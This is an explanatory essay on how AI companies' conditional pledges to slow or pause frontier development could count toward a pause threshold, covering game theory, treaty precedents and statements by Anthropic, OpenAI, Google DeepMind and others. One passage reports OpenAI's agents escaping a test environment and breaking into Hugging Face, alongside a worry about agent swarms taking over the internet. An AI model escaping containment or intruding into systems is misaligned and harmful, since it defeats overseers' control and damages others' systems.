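# Counting AI Companies' Conditional Pledges Toward the Threshold for a Pause

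## Conditional pauses and why company pledges might count

A conditional pause is an agreement in which participants commit in advance to stop some activity together once enough of them have joined. Until then, nobody has to stop. In artificial intelligence, the activity is frontier development, which means training models at or near the most capable level. The companies that do this are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

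The campaign group Stop The AI Race (2026) organised a march on several AI companies' San Francisco offices for 21 March 2026. It wants the head of each company to promise to stop frontier training if every other lab credibly stops too, with independent auditors checking. A promise that applies only if specified others do the same is a conditional pledge. The activation condition is the rule for deciding when enough participants have committed, and the threshold is the number or share it requires. Stop The AI Race sets the threshold at every lab, but a pledge could instead require most of the companies, or some mix of companies and states.

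The activation condition covers only the start of a pause. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic says a credible pause also needs terms specifying what ends it and who adjudicates.

AI companies already use the word "threshold" to mean a level of model capability. Their safety frameworks contain if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as protocols that start when a model reaches a set level. For example, a developer would tighten its security if a model could help novices make a biological weapon. A conditional pause depends instead on who else has signed. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, combines the two approaches by having developers pause together after a model fails a safety evaluation.

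International agreements are normally between states, as are those drafted for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), for example, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest labs said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Several have said they would slow or stop if their rivals did, though their conditions vary. Anyone designing a conditional pause now has to decide how to treat these statements.

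### Why each company continues

A small game shows the difficulty. Three companies, A, B and C, each choose whether to stop or continue. Each company starts with 6 points. A company that continues gains 3 points for itself (customers, investors, a place at the frontier), but it also takes 2 points from every company, including itself, because a catastrophe would harm all three. If *k* companies continue, a company that stops ends with 6 − 2*k* points and a company that continues ends with 9 − 2*k*. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters.

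| What B and C do | A's payoff if A continues | A's payoff if A stops |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 7 | 6 |
| One stops, one continues | 5 | 4 |
| Both continue | 3 | 2 |

In every row, A does better by continuing. B and C face the same table, so all three continue and each ends with 3, although each would have had 6 if all had stopped. Economists call this a collective action problem, and this version is a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

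People in and around the industry have described their position this way for years. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that competition between AI companies could produce this kind of problem, and listed five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. By summer 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the petition acknowledges no lab can slow down by itself.

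The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky does not accept the excuse. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote of the petition, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A company could stop alone, but in the bottom row of the table A would fall from 3 to 2 by doing so, while B and C would each rise from 3 to 5. Rosenbacke and colleagues take a more pessimistic view than the one in the table. They think a company that paused alone could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a formal model of the race with an intermediate result, in which rivals partly slow down when one lab does.

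The 7 in the top row is the number most open to dispute, since it means that A would still rather race even if both rivals had safely stopped. Suppose A's leaders feared a catastrophe enough, or cared little enough about a prize nobody else was chasing, that racing alone was worth only 5. A would then stop once it knew the others had, so everyone racing and everyone stopping would both be stable outcomes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) allows for both possibilities. Under its stronger assumptions, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium (an outcome that no player can improve on by changing course alone), even though joint restraint would be better for all. Under its weaker assumptions, there may be other equilibria too. It matters a good deal which game the companies are in, but nobody can tell from their statements.

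### What an assurance contract changes

An assurance contract removes the risk of stopping alone because each party commits to act if, and only if, enough others also commit. The Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* gives the example of donations to research or journalism. Crowdfunding sites that charge backers only when a project reaches its goal use the same idea.

Suppose A, B and C can each sign a pledge to stop if all three sign. If B and C have signed, A's signature moves everyone from 3 to 6. If either has not signed, A's signature has no effect, the race goes on and A still has 3. A cannot end up with the 2. Signing therefore never leaves A worse off, and sometimes it gains A three points.

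A lower threshold changes the incentives. Suppose two signatures out of three are enough. If only B has signed, A's signature activates the pause and A gets 4 instead of 3, while C carries on and gets 7. But if B and C have both signed, they will stop whatever A does, so A gets 7 by staying out and 6 by signing. Requiring every company to sign gives each one a veto, but any lower threshold rewards companies that stay out, so each has a reason to wait and hope that the others will fill the quota.

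Nobody signing is also a stable outcome. If A expects B and C to hold back, A neither gains nor loses by signing. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed that the organiser pay those who signed if the threshold is missed, so that signing beats not signing even when the effort fails. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that such bonuses worked in laboratory experiments run with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. In the table, any positive payment would break this tie between signing and not signing. It might not persuade a real board, since a company that signs has to plan for the possibility of stopping.

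The analogy with crowdfunding stops holding once the threshold is met. A crowdfunding site can collect the backers' money, but no one can hold a promise to stop training in escrow. Once the pause has started, A is back in the top row, where it gets 6 for keeping its word and 7 for quietly resuming. If the true figure for resuming is 5, A has little reason to break its promise. If it is 7, somebody has to detect the breach and penalize it. The auditors in Stop The AI Race's demand could detect it.

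### The Paris Agreement's double test

Treaty drafters have long experience of choosing thresholds. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, had two. According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page, it would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, had formally joined.

The Paris Agreement met its threshold for the number of countries before its threshold for their share of emissions. At a ceremony in New York on 21 September 2016, 31 countries joined, bringing the total to 60, but the UN (2016) put the 60 countries' combined share of emissions at only a little over 47.5%. Several EU countries then ratified, and the agreement met both thresholds on 5 October. The next day, UNESCO (2016) counted 74 parties with more than 58% of emissions. The agreement took effect on 4 November.

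The agreement needed both a minimum number of emitters and a minimum share of emissions to take effect, so neither 55 small emitters nor a few large ones could have started it on their own.

A similar test for AI could use computing power in place of emissions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading US developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together account for 54% of the five-company total, so a 55% threshold would require a third company. But Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from roughly 1 million to 2.5 million. If the true figure were near the top of that range and the other estimates were unchanged,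 those two companies would be enough to start the pause.

The emissions test also had uncertain numbers, but it did not count companies separately. A steelmaker's emissions counted toward the share of the country where its furnaces stood, whatever the steelmaker itself had promised.

### Pausing and pacing

Pledges can also only be counted together if they commit companies to the same thing, and much of what AI companies offered in 2026 was pacing, which means slowing the rate of capability improvement without halting all training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explicitly proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his proposal, training continues, but companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, confirm that they have. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,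 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition does not ask for a pause either. As The Decoder reads it, the signatories want to be able to brake if they need to.

The gap between the two can be large. Amodei has proposed, among other measures, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty, and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible instead. Lifland estimates that holding back a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research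 continues would cause a delay of two or three days. Finke notes that even a treaty limit on the computing power used for training would not amount to a pause, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models within the limit.

These estimates come from a model of AI progress that other forecasters might build differently. Whatever the estimates, counting pacing pledges toward the threshold for a pause is a problem because the companies that made them never agreed to stop.

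### For and against counting companies

The argument for counting companies starts with their small number. Epoch AI's hub page *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". If those few stopped, most frontier development would stop, even if no parliament had voted for a pause. Climate negotiators had no similarly small group of companies to rely on.

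Companies may also be ready to make pledges before their governments are. On 29 September 2026, in the same month as the lab leaders' calls to slow down, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Earlier that month, lawmakers behind three state-level AI safety laws had instead called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). If an activation condition counted only national governments, nothing from the United States would have counted toward it in either episode. A government worried about handicapping its own industry would also plausibly find it easier to sign once that industry had asked it to, though nobody has tested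 this.

However, a company's pledge cannot bind its host government, which has legal power over the company's development work. US officials used that power in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model. A company has no means of stopping its government from funding a competitor or pressing for work to resume.

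Today's executives also cannot easily bind their successors. Boards replace chief executives, owners sell, and policies can change even when the leadership and ownership stay the same. The organisers of the March protest complained that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, according to SFist (2026), and that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments while restructuring into a for-profit corporation. These are the campaigners' claims, but they suggest that even the people asking for new pledges do not think the old ones were permanent.

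A company also cannot bind its rivals, including those outside the count. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Based on that estimate, a year-long pause by the five US developers would give another developer time to reach the point where they stopped. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked "why would China wait?" if the US labs pace themselves. Protesters seem to have taken this worry seriously, since by July 2026 they were asking chief executives to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)", in the words of the organiser Trazzi, did the same. That condition makes a company's promise depend on a state's.

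A state can do more here than a company, since its law applies to every developer on its territory, including companies that do not exist yet. It can also reverse its commitment. Finke examined a series of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that their provisions on ending mainly specify how a state may leave.

The drafter of the activation condition therefore has to decide whether a company's pledge should count toward the threshold. If it does, the pledge needs a weight, which is the share of the threshold that one participant's commitment supplies. OpenAI could count as one signatory or as 28% of the five developers' computing power, and if the United States later signs as well, part of its contribution will already have been counted. The hardest case is a company-level trigger, an activation condition that company pledges can meet without any state commitment. Five companies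 would then have stopped in reliance on one another's pledges, and the drafter would need some reason to think the pause would last without a government to enforce it.

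## What each company has promised and on what condition

A count of pledges has to start from their wording, which is often weaker than the headlines about them. Six details determine what a statement could contribute to a pause: who made it, when, what the speaker promised to do, on what condition, what proof the speaker wants that others have met the condition, and how long the promised act would last. None of the main statements from 2026 includes all six, and the duration is most often missing.

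### Anthropic's June essay

Anthropic has made the most complete conditional pledge, in the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not yet achieved this, but that as of May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

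Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up. They wrote that if developers had some way to check that others around the world had really stopped, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

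"We" presumably means Anthropic as a whole, since the company trains frontier models. The verb "expect" makes the pledge weaker than it could be, because it only predicts what Anthropic will do. The pledge also allows either slowing or pausing, and doesn't specify how much Anthropic would slow. If every rival halted and Anthropic slowed only slightly, it could argue that it had done what it said.

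The condition requires that the means of verification exist and that the other developers then slow or stop. Favaro and Clark wrote "did so", which taken literally means that a rival's promise to stop would not be enough.

Favaro and Clark did not name the developers "at or near the frontier", and it is not obvious who they are. Z.ai, for example, may or may not be near enough, since its best open model trails the closed frontier by some months. Favaro and Clark added that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in multiple countries to stop under the same conditions. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a pause by American companies and their subsidiaries could technically meet that requirement without involving China.

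They treated proof most carefully, distinguishing between detecting that a rival is still training and meeting the higher standard of verifying that it has stopped. They thought even detection would be much harder than in earlier arms control. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, as evidence that verification can work, but noted that such regimes took decades to build, which is longer than AI developers have.

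The Institute promised to do research and take action toward building these verification systems. This promise doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and keeping it would bring the Institute's conditional promise closer to taking effect.

The only stated duration is "temporarily". Favaro and Clark thought a credible pause needs rules for ending it, but did not propose any.

### Amodei's three-step plan

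Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 in response to two developments. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

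The plan has three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so it would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

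Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, immediately and without conditions. In November Amodei reported that evaluators had started work. Any slowdown would come only from the second step, which Anthropic cannot carry out alone, and the third, which is up to governments.

Amodei also wrote that the second step, pacing within democracies, "will be limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If the democracies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

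Amodei comes closest to giving a duration with this ceiling, and it looks low for what the slowdown is supposed to achieve. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research before models become critically capable. Epoch AI found that the American lead in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, though the lead may be different on other measures. If the lead is that short, democracies acting alone could gain only about half of the one year he hoped for at minimum. The rest would have to come from widening the lead or from China slowing down too.

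Amodei's essay called for coordination with China, but also for measures that Beijing was bound to resent. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay urged Washington to withhold advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery from China, and to tighten enforcement against smugglers and against the remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry attacked the plan within two days.

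Even the international step stops short of a pause. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of agreement that Amodei had in mind, and a government could accept all of them and keep training models. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on models that can improve themselves, which Amodei compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent.

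### "Infeasible and undesirable"

The June pledge allows for a pause, so it seems at first to conflict with Amodei's November verdict on pausing. He introduced that verdict with "I continue to think", so he was presenting it as a view he already held.

"Infeasible" is the easier word to reconcile with Favaro and Clark's pledge. They made the pledge conditional on verification systems that did not yet exist, so a pause could be infeasible now and the pledge could still apply once those systems exist.

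"Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the June condition. Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first no longer applies if those states have verifiably stopped too. A pause delays AI's benefits whoever joins it, and if careful companies can already build AI safely at a slower pace, it is not clear why they should stop. Taken at face value, the November statement gives Anthropic grounds for declining a pause even if every rival met the June condition.

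Amodei also promised to stop if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently" about safety. This promise has no condition about rivals, so it is not a conditional pledge in the sense used here. It depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and Amodei did not say what evidence would change that judgment.

November's essay also explains why Anthropic might be reluctant to stop. Amodei argued that the company can pull others toward safer practices, and can do so more effectively when it leads, but he conceded that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes this position, interpreting it as racing to superintelligence in order to win a race on safety, which encourages others to join both races. A pause that everyone kept would preserve Anthropic's lead. If one rival cheated, Anthropic could lose its position and, on Amodei's theory,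 some of its influence over safety. This may be one reason Anthropic insists on verification in its statements about a pause.

In November, Amodei again asked for actions on pacing. His essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic had taken some first steps toward following them voluntarily, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next.

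### What Anthropic still promises

Amodei returned to the subject on X on 6 December, writing that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", "then yes, we should do it" (quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). Amodei thought the chances of such a pause were very low, especially the chances of it lasting long, but considered it worth trying.

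So a pause is desirable after all, at least if China takes part. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if November's is about the pauses Amodei considers realistic and December's is about one he considers unlikely. This is an interpretation, and the drafter's job would be much easier if Anthropic confirmed or corrected it.

Unlike June's wording, December's names China, which closes the London loophole. "Truly global" may also be stricter than June's condition about developers near the frontier, since it could cover countries with no frontier developer. June's "we expect that we would" predicted the company's own behaviour, while December's "we should do it" is only a view about what ought to happen. The December "we" is also ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story, interprets it as the US industry, which would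 make the post a policy recommendation by Amodei rather than a pledge by his company.

Press summaries have already changed the terms. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, says Amodei wants a "freeze", but Amodei said "pause". A freeze might mean holding capabilities at their current level or stopping all AI research, so a drafter who relied on the summary could write in an obligation that Amodei never mentioned.

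Amodei said a global pause could give safety research at least an extra year or two, according to AsiaOne. This matches the hope expressed in September and is the best clue to how long the pause would need to be, though it estimates the benefit and does not commit anyone to a length. Amodei thought a slowdown was more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security and export measures, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

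Anthropic is already carrying out one commitment, the embedded evaluators. It has also said it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Finally, it expects to slow or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same, and a cautious drafter would now add that those developers must include China's. Only this last position could count toward the threshold, and Anthropic stated it most firmly in an essay that its chief executive did not write.

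### Google DeepMind

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and every country joined. Hassabis said he thought he would.

No condition in this group is harder to meet than Hassabis's. Read literally, it requires agreement even from countries that have no frontier developers and no plans to have any, so one small company or country could release Google DeepMind by refusing. Hassabis probably meant something looser, such as every company and country that matters, but someone would then have to decide which ones those are. The promised act is also modest, since supporting a pause could mean only speaking in favor of one. Hassabis was answering an interviewer's hypothetical, and his answer does not establish that Google DeepMind's parent company,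 Alphabet, would agree to stop training.

By September Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Berkowitz. On the evening Amodei published his September essay, Hassabis wrote that it "points towards the right path forward" and added, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". His statement endorses Amodei's plan for pacing but specifies no action for Google DeepMind, no condition and no date, so it neither replaces the January answer nor makes it more definite.

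### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's essay within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post. He called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said that OpenAI "will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

The first part expresses agreement about a need, and the second is a promise that does not depend on what anyone else does. Altman explained further over the following days, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes several of the remarks. Altman said that progress would continue to be rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring has significant costs. Altman thought the work was well worth those costs and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should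 justify recklessness".

This is a modest slowdown, limited to whatever delay careful testing and monitoring cause. An outsider could not easily tell whether OpenAI had delivered it, because nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have gone. But Altman attached no condition about rivals. He also said, according to ABC News, that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That partly answers David Sacks, a former Trump official, who had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

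A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate compatible international approaches to several matters, including "determining when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI would help write the rules for stopping, which could be useful to the designers of a conditional pause, but Lehane did not say that it would stop when other companies did.

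An older commitment sounds much stronger. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

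The clause in OpenAI's Charter works very differently from a conditional pledge to pause, though people sometimes cite it as a promise to stop. In a conditional pause, a company stops because its rivals have stopped. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing because a rival was still going and was about to succeed, and OpenAI's staff and computers might then help that rival finish sooner. If every company paused, no project would be close to AGI and the clause would not apply. It also requires nothing of OpenAI while OpenAI is ahead, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is sufficiently "value-aligned". The clause might reduce the number of companies racing, which has some value for safety, but it cannot count toward the threshold for a pause.

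### SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), responded to Amodei's essay with a three-word post, "Dario is right." Berkowitz found this the most surprising of the day's endorsements because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk did not say what SpaceXAI would do, or even mention the embedded evaluators that Altman accepted on OpenAI's behalf.

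Meta has given the clearest refusal. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against the idea of a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reports. Meta's position affects more than its own share of computing power, because a pledge that applies only if every other frontier developer joins cannot take effect while Meta refuses, whatever Anthropic and Google DeepMind say.

In Microsoft's best-known statement, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in December 2025 that the company would not continue developing a system that might run away from human control. Like Amodei's parenthesis, this is a promise to stop for safety reasons regardless of what rivals do, and Microsoft would judge for itself when a system had become that dangerous.

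### China

Most of the statements about an actual pause make it depend on China. Hassabis's condition covers every country, Amodei's December condition names China, and Anthropic's June condition would include any Chinese developer close enough to the frontier.

At least one Chinese developer has made a conditional promise to stop. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others in agreeing not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below agreed limits. Like the if-then commitments in safety frameworks, this promise depends on a model's risks, so it would not require Z.ai to stop merely because American companies had.

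Berkowitz wrote in September 2026 that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American executives. In December, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's remarks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for prompt measures to keep AI from getting out of control and for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus", according to The News International. In the quoted remarks, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Her response was friendlier than the commerce ministry's in September, perhaps because this time Amodei was proposing something that China would join.

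It is also unclear whose agreement would satisfy a condition about "China". The government could order a halt, or the leading Chinese developers could stop voluntarily, and Amodei's post is consistent with either. The drafter will need to choose whether to count the Chinese state or developers such as Z.ai.

### Two documents that are not company pledges

The employees' petition of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is easy to confuse with a company promise. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei borrowed the phrase for the September essay and linked to the petition.

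The letter's signatories were making a request, and their employers did not sign it. An engineer at OpenAI cannot commit the company, however many colleagues agree. The letter is evidence that a pause or slowdown would have some support inside the companies, and executives may find a promise harder to break when their own staff have asked for it. But counting the letter toward the threshold would credit companies with a commitment they never made.

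The second text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company leaders did sign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed the two-page document on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign it.

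The six companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved

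They will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Under these terms, a company could set up all four layers and still train its next model as fast as before, provided that the controls worked. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

Zuckerberg's signature shows why the accord should not be counted as a pledge to pause. Less than two weeks after news of his opposition to a coordinated slowdown, he told an audience at the White House that the companies had agreed to multiple layers of auditing and controls, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. The two positions are consistent because he had agreed only to those measures.

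Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The third layer does resemble them, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than the evaluators in Amodei's plan, who would have an office, a badge and a company laptop.

The list of signatories is the most encouraging part for a drafter. It includes all five US developers in Epoch AI's computing estimates, so one text signed on one day can cover the American frontier. But the text they signed required little of them and did not depend on China.

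### The statements compared

In this table a dash means that the speaker gave no such term.

| Speaker and date | Act promised | Condition | Proof required | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with another project and assist it | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | – | – |
| Suleyman (Microsoft), December 2025 | Stop developing a dangerous system | The system might escape human control | – | – |
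| Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2026 | Support a pause | Every other company and every country joins | – | – |
| Anthropic Institute, June 2026 | Slow down or pause (an expectation) | Other developers at or near the frontier do the same | Working systems for verifying that others have stopped | "Temporarily" |
| Lehane (OpenAI), September 2026 | Advocate international approaches to when development should slow or stop | – | – | – |
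| Amodei (Anthropic), 12 September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators' own access | Ongoing |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Slow down with other companies (a proposal) | Coordination among democracies, with government support | Embedded evaluators | Limited by the US lead over China |
| Musk (SpaceXAI), 12 September 2026 | None; agrees with Amodei | – | – | – |
| Altman (OpenAI), 12 September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators; agrees on the need for pacing | None | The evaluators' own access | – |
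| Hassabis, 12 September 2026 | None; endorses the direction of Amodei's essay | – | – | – |
| Zuckerberg (Meta), September 2026 | None; opposes a coordinated slowdown | – | – | – |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Stop | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely | – | – |
| Amodei, 6 December 2026 | Join a pause ("we should do it") | The pause is truly global and includes China | The pause is verifiable | – |

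## Deciding which statements qualify as pledges

Before counting pledges, the drafter needs a rule for which statements qualify. Nobody seems to have published one for a pause on AI development, so the rule below is a proposal. A statement must meet all six requirements to qualify.

1. The speaker must have authority to bind the company. Chief executives change their minds and leave their jobs, so a pledge needs a resolution of the board, and the consent of the parent company if there is one.
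2. The pledge must define the act. A promise to halt training, a promise to slow down and a promise to speak in favour of a pause do not add up to anything.
3. An outsider must be able to observe whether the condition holds. If the company only has to act once it is satisfied about its rivals, the company alone decides when its promise falls due.
4. The pledge must state a duration, or at least a minimum. Otherwise a company could keep its word by stopping for a weekend.
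5. The company must consent to verification. In the three-company game, A gains by quietly resuming during a pause, so B and C need some way to catch it. Unless a government orders it, inspectors cannot enter a data centre without the owner's permission.
6. The company must give notice before it withdraws, and stay stopped in the meantime. If A resumes overnight, B and C drop from 6 to 4 before they can react.

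### An interview answer and a written policy

Conditional statements about a pause range from informal remarks to written policies approved by a company's board. At the informal end, Demis Hassabis said in an answer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a board-approved policy, and Appendix A of version 3.4 contains commitments that depend on competitors. That version took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

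Two of these commitments could make Anthropic delay its work. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress by helping with research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this," the company promises, but only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead".
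- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and will delay until it can.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards if it could adopt them at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

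| Requirement | Hassabis, January 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Fails: the head of a subsidiary was answering a hypothetical | Passes: the board approves the policy |
| Defined act | Fails: "support" could mean giving a speech | Partly: Anthropic will delay development, but only "as needed" |
| Observable condition | Partly: anyone could check who had joined, but he did not say which companies matter | Fails: Anthropic judges the evidence about its rivals |
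| Duration | Fails: he gave none | Partly: the delay ends when Anthropic has its safety argument or loses its lead |
| Verification | Fails: he offered none | Partly: outsiders review procedures and some risk reports, but nobody has to confirm a delay |
| Notice | Fails: he mentioned none | Fails: a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it |

Neither statement qualifies, although Anthropic's policy comes closer than Hassabis's interview answer. Hassabis's condition is easier to observe. It is almost impossible to meet, but everyone would know if it had been met. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgment, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell.

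The policy also has the wrong trigger for a pause. Anthropic's obligations depend on its lead and its rivals' safety measures, and rivals could stop training without changing those obligations. If every other frontier developer halted tomorrow, Anthropic would probably be in the lead, so if it had a highly capable model, it would need a strong safety argument before continuing. But if it could make that argument, it could keep training while the others were paused. This is hardly a fault in the policy, since Anthropic was not writing terms for a pause, but it means the appendix adds nothing to the count.

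### A pledge that would pass

A company that wanted to be counted could sign something like this:

> The Company, by resolution of its board and with the consent of any parent company, will stop training all AI models that have used, or would use, more than 10^26 computing operations. It will stop 14 days after the Registrar certifies that every developer on the attached list has signed this pledge, and will not resume for at least 12 months. From the date of certification, the Registrar's inspectors may enter the Company's data centres, read its computing records and interview its staff. The Company may withdraw early only by publishing a board resolution, and must not resume this training for 90 days after doing so.

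The Registrar is whoever keeps the count, and all the numbers are placeholders. Twelve months is the low end of the extra time that Dario Amodei hoped to gain for safety research. Ninety days is a guess at how long the other companies would need to change the departing company's mind or plan their own response.

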